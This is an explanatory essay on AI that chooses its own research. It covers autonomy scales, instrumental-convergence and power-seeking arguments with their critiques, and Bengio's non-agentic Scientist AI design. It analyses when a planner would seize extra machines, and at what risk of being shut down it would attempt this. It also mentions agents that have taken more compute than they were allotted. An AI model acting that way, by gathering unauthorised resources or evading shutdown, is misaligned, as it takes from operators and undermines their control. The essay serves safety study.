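# AI that chooses its own research: agency, resource seeking and the human role in setting problems

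## What it means for an AI to direct its own research

Computers have taken part in scientific research since the 1960s, when Stanford University's DENDRAL program began to infer the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. In nearly all such work, a person has chosen the question and the machine has helped to answer it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much more of the work of answering. Research agents are systems built on language models that plan, run and interpret experiments with software or laboratory tools. They can also search the literature, form hypotheses and write papers. An agent could choose the question too, and if it did so for months, it would have a research agenda (a set of questions to pursue over time, with their order and priority) that no person had drawn up.

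That change raises two questions. Does directing its own research turn a scientific tool into an agent, with open-ended goals and perhaps reasons to gather resources for them? And what do people give up if they keep the choice of questions for themselves as a precaution? Both are hard to answer while "directing research" stays vague, because a research project contains many decisions and people don't have to hand them all over at once.

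### The decisions in one project

Adam was a laboratory robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own through cycles of hypothesis and experiment, though King led the work on Adam and so is not a neutral judge. Adam held background biology and a set of competing hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with robotic equipment, interpreted the data, revised the probability of each hypothesis, and repeated the cycle.

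Behind a project like this lie at least seven decisions:

- which area to work in (yeast genetics, say, or cancer drugs)
- which specific question to ask there
- which experiments to run
- how to split the budget of money, time, materials and computing power between them
- what result would count as success
- when to stop
- what to report

Adam chose the experiments, but people chose the area and the kind of question, and fixed the logical language in which Adam could state a hypothesis. The people were therefore the problem-setters, meaning those who decide which question to work on.

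In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped 28 workflows, nearly all of them physical, and looked at six decisions that people can delegate: getting the sample to the instrument, preparing it, selecting the next experiment, choosing how to measure, interpreting the signal and confirming the claim. A scripted platform can prepare and measure samples while a person selects experiments and interprets the signals, or an optimisation program can select the experiments while a person mixes the chemicals. Xu and colleagues describe the six decisions as "a dependency graph, not an automation ladder". They treat the scientific objective as an input from a person or institution rather than a seventh machine decision, which is partly a matter of definition but also fits the systems they reviewed.

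An AI can also run experiments on its own without deciding what counts as success or when to stop. In the most autonomous arrangement that *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) recommends to mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, the person provides a question, goals, metrics and constraints. The agent then runs one experiment after another without waiting for permission, and the person occasionally reads its report and changes the priorities. The main weakness of this arrangement is that the agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail.

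The same software can divide research between people and AI in several ways. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research pipeline with seven settings, which differ in where work stops until a person accepts or rejects what the AI proposes. One setting has no such approval gates. Another has three, at the screening of the literature, the design of the experiments and the final quality check. A third lets people intervene only before the experiments, when the system is forming hypotheses, and a fourth only afterwards, when it is analysing results and drafting the paper. A user can therefore change who has a say over the hypothesis without changing the underlying model.

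Budgets raise a separate issue, most clearly in companies that use AI to build better AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, distinguishes direction-setting from authorization. Direction-setting means deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization means approving consequential steps, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. An AI could have the power to set direction but not to authorize, so that it would propose and pursue a line of work but need approval before the expensive steps. The report's definition of direction-setting combines choosing the question with choosing the experiments, which Adam's designers kept separate. The difference matters because in one Anthropic project the report cites, AI agents designed every experiment and setting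 the direction was the only meaningful task left to the human.

### What makes a system an agent

Agency is the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions a system can take in the world, such as running code, spending money or ordering materials. A person with complete locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are.

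Goal-directedness is a tendency to prefer some states of the world to others and to act to bring them about. Bengio and colleagues describe it as breaking a symmetry. All else being equal, a goal-directed system favours one outcome over another, as a chess program favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but it acquires a preference if its designer doubles the weight of one class. On this account, a language model that has only been trained on human text is not goal-directed either. It usually becomes goal-directed through further training on human feedback, and a prompt that supplies goals can also make it so.

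The third pillar, intelligence, covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers that worry them most, in which people lose control of it, and that removing one pillar would remove most of the danger. They are therefore interested in non-agentic AI, which is built to answer or predict and has no lasting goals of its own or freedom to act. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would leave the research agenda to people.

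When Adam chose an experiment, it had a standard based on the research question, because a good experiment was one that separated the hypotheses. Choosing the question itself requires a view of what is worth finding out, which no set of observations contains. A person might write that view down beforehand ("prefer questions that bear on childhood disease"), in which case the person still sets the problem indirectly. Or the system might have picked up preferences of its own in training, in which case self-direction does draw on goal-directedness as Bengio and colleagues define it. A long research programme also moves a system towards goal-directedness, since they argue that a goal needs a persistent state to keep track of it, and months of connected research already require that kind of memory.

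A system's power to pursue a research question depends on its affordances, the actions it can take. A system that could only print the question it thought most important would have very little of this power. A list of questions ranked by how informative the answers are likely to be is arguably still a prediction, and it becomes an agenda when a person or a machine starts to act on it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cut agency up differently. They score a system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

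- autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction or control
- causal efficacy, how much the system can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter
- goal complexity, how intricate a goal the system can form or pursue
- generality, the range of tasks and fields in which it works well

The efficacy score depends on where the system acts. An AI that can make only small changes in a physical setting scores 3, the same as one that makes substantial changes through human intermediaries. Each system gets four separate scores instead of a single grade. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. When it has tools to work with, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, also scores 3 for autonomy, but it scores 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality.

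Choosing one's own research falls under goal complexity, one of the dimensions on which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile AI systems. At level 4, a system breaks a hard goal into many subgoals and balances them. At level 5, it generates its own goal structures without a fixed limit and interprets objectives that people have left underspecified. None of the four systems they profile reaches level 5. A robotic laboratory that ran unattended for a year towards an assigned target would score high on autonomy but below the top level on goal complexity. A program that invented its own questions and submitted them to a committee would score higher on goal complexity and lower on autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that complex goals are hard to check. An evaluator can compare a summary with one written by a person, but has no such reference for a long plan full of trade-offs. Work on a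 self-chosen question is even harder to check, because there is no original instruction to compare it against.

### Six levels of research autonomy

For science in particular, King proposes a scale of six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Carries out the calculations and searches people ask for | Form the question and hypotheses, design the experiments, draw the conclusions |
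| 1: task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow autonomy | Joins several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme; select and approve repeatedly |
| 3: closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
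| 4: research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports, within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates concepts and methods, runs extended programmes | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

Adam fits level 3, as do many self-driving laboratories, in which software picks each new experiment based on the results of the last one and robots carry it out.

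The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most here. A level 4 system already chooses questions of its own. If it were told to look for treatments for a particular disease, it might spend three months on a protein that nobody had mentioned. But it would not conclude that the disease was the wrong thing to study and move to another, as a level 5 system could. At level 5, the machine takes over from people the job of judging which problems are important and choosing which to study.

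King does not expect longer chains of automated work to be enough for an AI to direct its own research. He thinks the system would have to change how it represents a problem, invent new kinds of experimental action, detect when an instrument is inadequate and distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment. In August 2026 he wrote that no existing system had the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and that current systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important.

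The distinction between levels 4 and 5 is less sharp than it appears in the table, because it depends on how broad the "broad field" is. People who tell a system to study one family of enzymes have set the problem in any ordinary sense, but if they tell it to improve human health, they leave it nearly every choice that a level 5 system would have, and the level 4 label makes little practical difference. Level 5 rules out human intervention in the discovery process, but people could still control the money or the safety rules from outside.

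In *ZGCM-1*, the ZGCM Team (2026) used AI agents throughout the building of a small language model, then asked nine core contributors to rate the agents' autonomy on 11 kinds of task. Their five-level scale has the same top boundary as King's. At level 4 the AI works independently towards objectives that people define, and at level 5 it also finds the objectives. The team placed experimentation, monitoring and deployment at level 4, and the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2. Only one of the 99 ratings was a 5. These are rough ratings by a team of its own project, but the gap between running experiments and deciding what to design is wide.

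Larger companies show a similar pattern, though the public evidence is more limited. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve its work. A person still makes the request, and people still set the higher-level direction at the leading companies.

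The same level number can mean different things on different authors' scales. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives its highest grade, also a 4, to systems that feed their results back into the next step, a standard closer to King's level 3. By that standard, The AI Scientist, a 2024 program that produces machine-learning papers from idea to manuscript, is already at level 4. Yet 21 of the 24 runnable systems in the survey have at least one point where a human can step in. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also has 4 as its top level, but it grades systems by who controls the workflow, who carries out the work and who has the authority to validate it. A system can therefore do most of the work and stay at level 2 because people decide whether to accept the result.

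None of these numbers measures intelligence, and King says so explicitly of his own. He wants capability, reliability, scientific significance and risk reported separately from autonomy. A level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work, and a very capable system may run under close supervision for safety or legal reasons. In practice, people often confuse these properties. Most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

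The danger posed by a highly autonomous agent also depends on what it can do without human approval. Pistillo and colleagues suggest plotting autonomy on one axis and, on the other, the affordances and permissions that agents can use without that approval. They expect the worst risks where autonomy and affordances are both high. They contrast an agent assigned to make code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new kinds of model, which could influence how the next AI is trained and tested. Among the affordances, they single out computing power, which limits the number and size of the experiments an agent can run.

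## Why choosing its own research might lead an AI to seek resources

A research agent with more computing power can usually get more done. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, this is one reason capable AI systems will tend to gather resources whatever they are working on. If the argument is correct, an AI with its own research agenda has a motive to acquire computers, money and laboratory time that nobody gave it. But the argument has serious critics, and it applies to some decisions in a research project much more than to others.

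### Resources as a means to almost any goal

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps to reach another goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving AI systems would come to behave much like the rational agents of economic theory, and would then tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. A later version of the argument, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. So it has a reason to get both, which it could do by breaking into computers or robbing banks. It also has a reason to start early, because it can then use what it gets for longer and keep others from getting it first.

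Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual form, which has four steps:

1. An intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it wants for its own sake.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, certain things raise the chance of success, such as staying in operation and having more resources.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
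4. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things, even if their final goals have nothing in common.

These steps don't require an AI to be greedy or hostile. Bostrom compares instrumental goals to filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble, though hardly anyone has a drive to do it. His argument that an agent has reason to keep itself in operation assumes a final goal that "extends some way into the future", and this assumption matters for research.

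Research seems a natural setting for resource seeking. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and turned the whole planet into computers to help. Experimental science also needs physical equipment. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing it physically stays high. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market. An AI scientist with many hypotheses and little equipment to test them would have an obvious use for more equipment.

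### A planner and a second machine

Suppose a planner has T steps and one machine, which can run one experiment per step. It can also use one step to obtain a second machine, after which it can run two experiments per step. It completes T experiments with only the first machine, or 2(T − 1) if it obtains the second one in the first step. The second machine therefore increases the total whenever T is greater than 2. With ten steps, the planner completes 18 experiments instead of 10.

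This planner simply wants as many experiments as possible. A planner that wants to answer a question may be in a different position.

| What the planner is trying to do | With one machine | With a second machine | Reason to get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete as many experiments as possible in 10 steps | 10 experiments | 18 experiments | Yes |
| Settle a question that takes 6 experiments, by step 10 | Succeeds | Succeeds | No |
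| Settle the same question by step 5 | Fails, one experiment short | Succeeds at step 4 | Yes |
| Settle the same question as early as possible | Step 6 | Step 4 | Yes |
| Settle a question that takes 15 experiments, by step 10 | Fails | Succeeds at step 9 | Yes |

If six experiments settle the question, there are ten steps to do them in and finishing early brings no benefit, the second machine adds nothing because one is enough to complete the goal. An agenda without an end can never be completed, because another experiment would always add something.

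The ceiling is less reliable if the planner is uncertain how many experiments it needs. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that six will be enough and a 10% chance that it will need fifteen. With ten steps, the second machine raises its chance of settling the question from 90% to 100%, and a planner with no other goal would get the machine for that last 10%. For the same reason, Minsky's machine could have a use for a planet's worth of computers even though its only goal is one proof.

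With an endless agenda, the planner may also have reason to keep gathering machines after the second. Suppose that another machine is always available for one step of work, and that no experiments run while the planner is getting it. If the planner has T steps and spends k of them gathering, it completes (k + 1)(T − k) experiments. With ten steps, the most it can complete is 30, which takes four or five steps of gathering. With 100 steps, the most is 2,550, which takes 49 or 50. A steady supply of machines at one step each is unrealistic, but the example shows how a system with no interest in machines for their own sake could spend about half its time acquiring them.

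The motive is weaker when a second machine takes longer to get or trying to get it is riskier. If getting the machine takes five steps, it is worth having only when the planner has more than ten. The operators might also notice the attempt and shut the planner down before it runs any experiments. If the machine takes one step to get and the planner has ten, it should try only if the chance of shutdown is below about 44%. Above that, it can expect fewer than the ten experiments it could run safely without the second machine. Having more steps raises this limit, but never above 50% for a single extra machine.

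### What Turner and colleagues proved

The planner in the example has a known goal, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to prove a result about agents whose goals are unknown. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

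They define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s. V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

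In their main illustration, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down, which leaves it in one state forever. In the right-hand room it can settle in either of two states. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of a settled position in the right-hand room is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, because having more options raises the expected reward of the best one.

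Turner and colleagues take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions make each action optimal. Suppose the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open to it after another. Under some conditions on which states the agent can reach, the first action is then optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second. They also proved that agents which maximise their average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any one state that they can never leave. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as such a state, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it better to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

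The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. The environment must also have the right symmetries. The count gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, although some goals may be much more likely than others in practice.

The motive to seek resources also depends on how much the agent values future rewards. When γ is 0, the agent considers only its next reward, and if the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, it is no more likely to enter the room with more options. The value of the second machine also depends on γ. On an endless agenda, running one experiment at every step has a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ). Giving up the first step to get the machine and then running two experiments at every later step has a value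 of 2γ/(1 − γ). The machine is therefore worth getting only if γ is greater than 1/2, so even an endless agenda gives an agent no motive to get it if the agent discounts the future heavily enough.

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower others.

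### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The philosophers Gallow (*Instrumental Divergence*) and Thorstad (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026) object to the move from step 2 of Bostrom's argument to step 4, because a resource may be useful without being worth the trouble of getting. Gallow notes that a billion dollars might help with a person's aims, yet most people sensibly don't try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI that only wanted to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources on the way. Similarly, the planner with one or two steps left has nothing to gain from a second machine.

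Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He therefore separates three claims: that power would help many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third would support the argument for catastrophe, and he finds that the leading arguments don't establish it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying all its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people in them.

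For a research laboratory, though, most of the problems that matter are much less serious than a catastrophe. An agent that takes computing time from other projects is a problem for its operators even if it would never hurt anyone to get more.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they mainly concern avoiding shutdown, which is different from gathering resources or taking control.

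In his next objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that he calls Dreamland. An agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most goals would lead an agent to enter Dreamland. Designers would then have an easy way to make AI safe. A defender of the theorem could answer that an intelligent agent would realise that the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

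The remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, so it matters little what it would do if the same rewards were shuffled among different outcomes. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have ended up with those values swapped. Similarly, training can make some goals far more likely than others, and counting all goals equally leaves this out.

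Language models learn a lot about what people value. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. That is some evidence against the crudest version of the worry, but a refusal in conversation shows little about how an agent with tools will behave over months of work. The tumour plan is also easier to recognise as wrong than using an idle server without permission, and AI agents have already taken more time or computing power than their operators gave them.

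Gallow tests the convergence thesis formally by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Such an agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general lean towards acquiring resources, but none of the formal examples contains an action much like getting a second machine, so any conclusion about that case depends largely on how one models it. If the machine gave the planner more experiments to choose between later, the lean towards further choices might favour getting it.

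Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the idea that agents tend to keep their desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This matters for long research programmes, because equipment that an agent gathers in the first month serves its present goal only if it still has that goal when it uses the equipment.

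*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited form of the thesis in reply to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and he treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will give something up or take some risk to do so. Money, energy and computing power might have this effect, although Tarsney concedes that the assumption that a resource helps with every possible end is an idealisation.

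The second machine fits the weaker of these results. With ten steps, a planner can complete anything from 0 to 10 experiments without the machine and anything from 0 to 18 with it. If the planner cares only about the number of experiments, getting the machine keeps every option and adds more. A planner with unknown goals is therefore more likely than not to get the machine, but it isn't certain to, because a planner that needs only six experiments does equally well without it.

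The result changes if the planner can also care about how it got the machine. Once it has taken the machine from the laboratory next door, it can no longer run ten experiments without having taken anything. Taking the machine then rules out one outcome while making others possible, and Tarsney's theorem no longer applies. Gallow argues that real decisions are like this and that many formal treatments leave it out. Tarsney answers that, for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. That is reasonable when nothing is known about how the agent was made. But developers who have trained an AI to respect other people's property know something about its goals, though they may not know how well the training worked.

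Tarsney also limits his own argument by proving that no complete ranking of situations by power can correctly predict every choice that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to make. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes terrible wants the power to bring about the few good ones. The predictions are firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. A research agent that might acquire one more machine, in a world full of other laboratories and institutions, is far from having that chance. Tarsney thinks that in such a world, knowing that power is useful may help relatively little in predicting what agents will do.

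### Which parts of self-direction matter

The general argument therefore leaves a good deal open, and the details of a particular system matter more. The planner has a reason to get the second machine only if more experiments would serve its goal and it plans far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh what it gives up to get the machine. To act on that reason, it also needs a way to get the machine. The powers involved in directing research affect these conditions in different ways.

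A planner can have a reason to seek resources without choosing its own question. If a person assigned it the question that takes fifteen experiments, it would need the second machine to answer it within ten steps. Choosing doesn't always create such a reason either, since a planner that chose the six-experiment question would have no use for the machine. But choosing can increase the need for resources. If the planner takes up a new question whenever it settles an old one, and values each new answer, it will always have a use for more experiments. It may also choose questions that need expensive equipment. The same freedom could instead reduce the need, because a planner with one machine could choose questions that one machine can answer, which a planner with an assigned question can't do.

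This depends partly on what it means to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that convergence arguments need an account of this. If promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it, then the second machine promotes answering the six-experiment question only while one machine might not be enough.

The planner can have a motive to get another machine even if it doesn't select the experiments. If a person gave it a list of eighteen to run in order, it would still need two machines to finish them in ten steps. Skilful selection can even weaken the motive, because a planner that picks informative experiments might need only six to settle a question that would otherwise take fifteen. It matters more whether the planner can choose to use a step for something other than experiments. If it has to run an experiment at every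 step, it can never stop to get a machine.

Tomašev and colleagues want autonomous AI scientists to have some of this broader power. They argue that these systems must weigh the expected value of testing a hypothesis against its cost, and imagine AI agents and human researchers negotiating and trading for scarce resources. Seeking resources would then be part of an agent's job, and operators would have to tell whether it was bidding for laboratory time or taking it without permission.

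An AI that chooses its own research has reason to seek resources only if its planning horizon is long enough. How long depends on what it must give up to get them and on the risk. The horizon is how far ahead the AI considers the consequences of an action when choosing it, not how long the AI runs. A laboratory program could pick the most informative next experiment every hour for a year without ever giving up one experiment now to run two later.

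It may be hard, however, to build a system that does well on long and varied projects without something like a long horizon. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI able to succeed at long tasks will also want things, meaning that its behaviour will keep steering towards particular outcomes. He considers it almost a contradiction to imagine the ability without the wanting. To finish a long project, a system must keep finding ways around obstacles that nobody foresaw, and a shortage of machines would be another obstacle to get around.

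Critics reply that the surrounding program can supply the persistence. Ordinary software can prompt a language model for a plan, have it criticise the plan, carry out the steps, save a summary and start again. The program keeps the project going for months, while the model handles one request at a time and need not carry any goal from one situation to another.

Whether the persistence comes from the saved objective or from the model itself may make little difference to whether the system seeks the second machine. If the saved objective is to complete as many experiments as possible and the model plans competently, a plan will eventually include getting the machine. The source matters more for control, because people can read a written objective, put an end date on it or stop the program, whereas a goal that formed inside the model during training is much harder to find and change. There is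 no agreed test of how tool-like a model in such a loop remains, so the disagreement with Soares is hard to settle. Even if he is right, a system that wants to finish a long task need not want unlimited resources. It could work around every obstacle to answering the six-experiment question and still have no use for a second machine.

The planner would also have a motive to seek resources even if it didn't judge its own success. If a fixed outside procedure scores its results and the score keeps rising with every experiment, the planner has the same reason to get the machine. That reason disappears only if the score has a maximum that the planner can reach with what it already has. A planner that judges its own work is less predictable. It might decide that six experiments were not enough and run sixty more to be sure, or it might call the question settled after two. Stopping at two would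 reduce its need for resources, but the answer would be worth less.

A planner needs some control over resources to act on a motive to seek more. One that can only divide up a fixed budget stops when the budget runs out, while one that can enlarge the budget, by spending money, opening accounts or using other people's machines, can act on whatever reason it has for wanting more. A planner that can only write messages could still ask people for a second machine. They could weigh the request against other uses of the money, though a persuasive planner might influence their decision.

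## Scientist AI: a design that answers questions and leaves the agenda to people

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025 would estimate how likely statements are to be true. It is meant to have no goal that more equipment could serve, and so no reason to ask for any. People would decide what to study, use the estimates to choose experiments, and run the experiments themselves.

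### From observations to an answer

Scientist AI combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates theories that might explain a set of observations, written as statements about causes and effects. It gives each theory a probability based on how well the theory predicts the observations and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so a theory 10 bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely.

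The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and gives the probability that the answer is right by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories remain about how a drug works, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the first is true, the drug has a 90% chance of helping a certain group of patients, and if the second is true, a 20% chance. The inference machine should answer 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. A system that adopted the more likely theory would answer 90%, which is the kind of overconfidence Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.

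Real questions involve far too many theories to add up one by one, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average. Much of its training could use imaginary cases generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network. That network can practise on as many games as computers can generate from the rules. Bengio's group expects science to be similar, because theories should be much simpler than the work of using them to answer questions. So far, though, researchers have tried these methods only in narrow fields with short theories.

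The system also has to learn from human writing without believing all of it. It treats a text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and infers separately whether the claim is true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. The system would learn about the people who wrote them, but would not need to change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

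Two further features are meant to keep Scientist AI from having goals. First, the inference machine has no memory between queries. Each query starts a fresh copy, and the same query always gets the same answer. Second, nothing that happens after somebody uses an answer would affect the system's training score. An AI agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results, can get more reward by changing its surroundings. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data. Every well-posed query has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. Real training only approximates that ideal, but Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it.

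*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) updates the design. A Predictor gives the probabilities, and an Explainer suggests intermediate statements that may help, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. The Predictor can answer directly or average over those statements, and the two answers should agree. In the drug example, both should be 62%. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether ordinary frontier models already have this consistency, points out that without it an answer depends on how somebody breaks the question down. The Explainer doesn't have to be reliable, because the Predictor judges each statement it offers.

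### Choosing an informative experiment

In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, the world model first assigns probabilities to competing theories. An experiment generator then proposes experiments whose results would help tell the theories apart. People run or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

An experiment is informative if its result is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. In standard notation, the expected information gain of an experiment e is:

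EIG(e) = H(T) − Σ P(r | e) × H(T | e, r)

T stands for the theories and r for a possible result, and the sum runs over all results. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each theory. The formula takes the current uncertainty and subtracts the uncertainty expected after seeing the result.

The uncertainty between two equally likely theories is one bit. If a test points to the true theory 90% of the time, the theory it points to will then have a probability of 90%. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits.

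| Test | Uncertainty now | Expected uncertainty afterwards | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 100% of the time | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Right 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Right 70% of the time | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Right 50% of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Right 90% of the time, when one theory already has a probability of 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.12 bits |

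A laboratory would have to run the 70% test seven times, with independent errors, to expect to learn more than it would from one run of the 90% test. The last row shows that even a good test adds little information when a question is nearly settled.

Calculating the gain exactly for realistic problems would mean going through every theory and every result, so Bengio and colleagues would train another network to estimate it from imaginary experiments. The system picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory from its distribution, and draws a result as if that theory were true. It divides the probability of the result under that theory by the result's overall probability and takes the logarithm. In the 90% test, each result has an overall probability of 50%. The result agrees with the theory nine times out of ten, which gives log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85, and disagrees one time in ten, which gives log₂(0.1/0.5)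 = −2.32. The average is again 0.53 bits.

The experiment generator would be a GFlowNet that learns from these estimates. A GFlowNet is a type of network that samples options in proportion to a score instead of always returning the best one, so people would see a range of options. If the score were the information gain, the generator would propose the 90% test about four and a half times as often as the 70% test.

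This generator scores experiments one at a time, so acquiring a second machine would score zero bits because it reveals nothing about the theories. If the designers had it score whole programmes of twenty experiments, a programme that began by acquiring the machine might score highest. People would still have to approve that programme before anyone acquired anything.

### What people still decide

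People would choose the domain, ask the questions, approve the experiments and carry them out. Bengio and colleagues think that systems specialised in one field may be enough for most research, in which case people would choose the domain before training began. A second copy of Scientist AI would screen the proposed experiments for danger and ethical problems. People would also set the budget and the standard of success, and decide when to stop. This arrangement is at about level 2 on King's scale, below the robot scientist Adam, which ran its own experiments.

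Ranking experiments is nevertheless part of setting an agenda. For a laboratory that has chosen its question, the ranking could determine most of the next month's work. But it doesn't measure whether the question was worth asking, because one bit of information about the colour of a beetle counts as much as one bit about a cancer treatment. If people asked for the most informative experiment in all of biology, they would get experiments on questions that are uncertain and easy to test, whether or not anyone needed the answers. They can avoid this by asking only about theories that bear on a problem they care about.

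The measure also leaves out cost unless somebody adds it. If one run of the 90% test costs eight times as much as one run of the 70% test, seven runs of the cheaper test are better value. Somebody has to decide how much a bit of information is worth in money, time or laboratory animals.

The world model also influences which experiments score well, because the formula counts only what an experiment reveals about theories the model has generated. An experiment that could overturn all of those theories may therefore score poorly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no feasible search can guarantee finding every good theory. They suggest giving the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least doesn't miss a known one.

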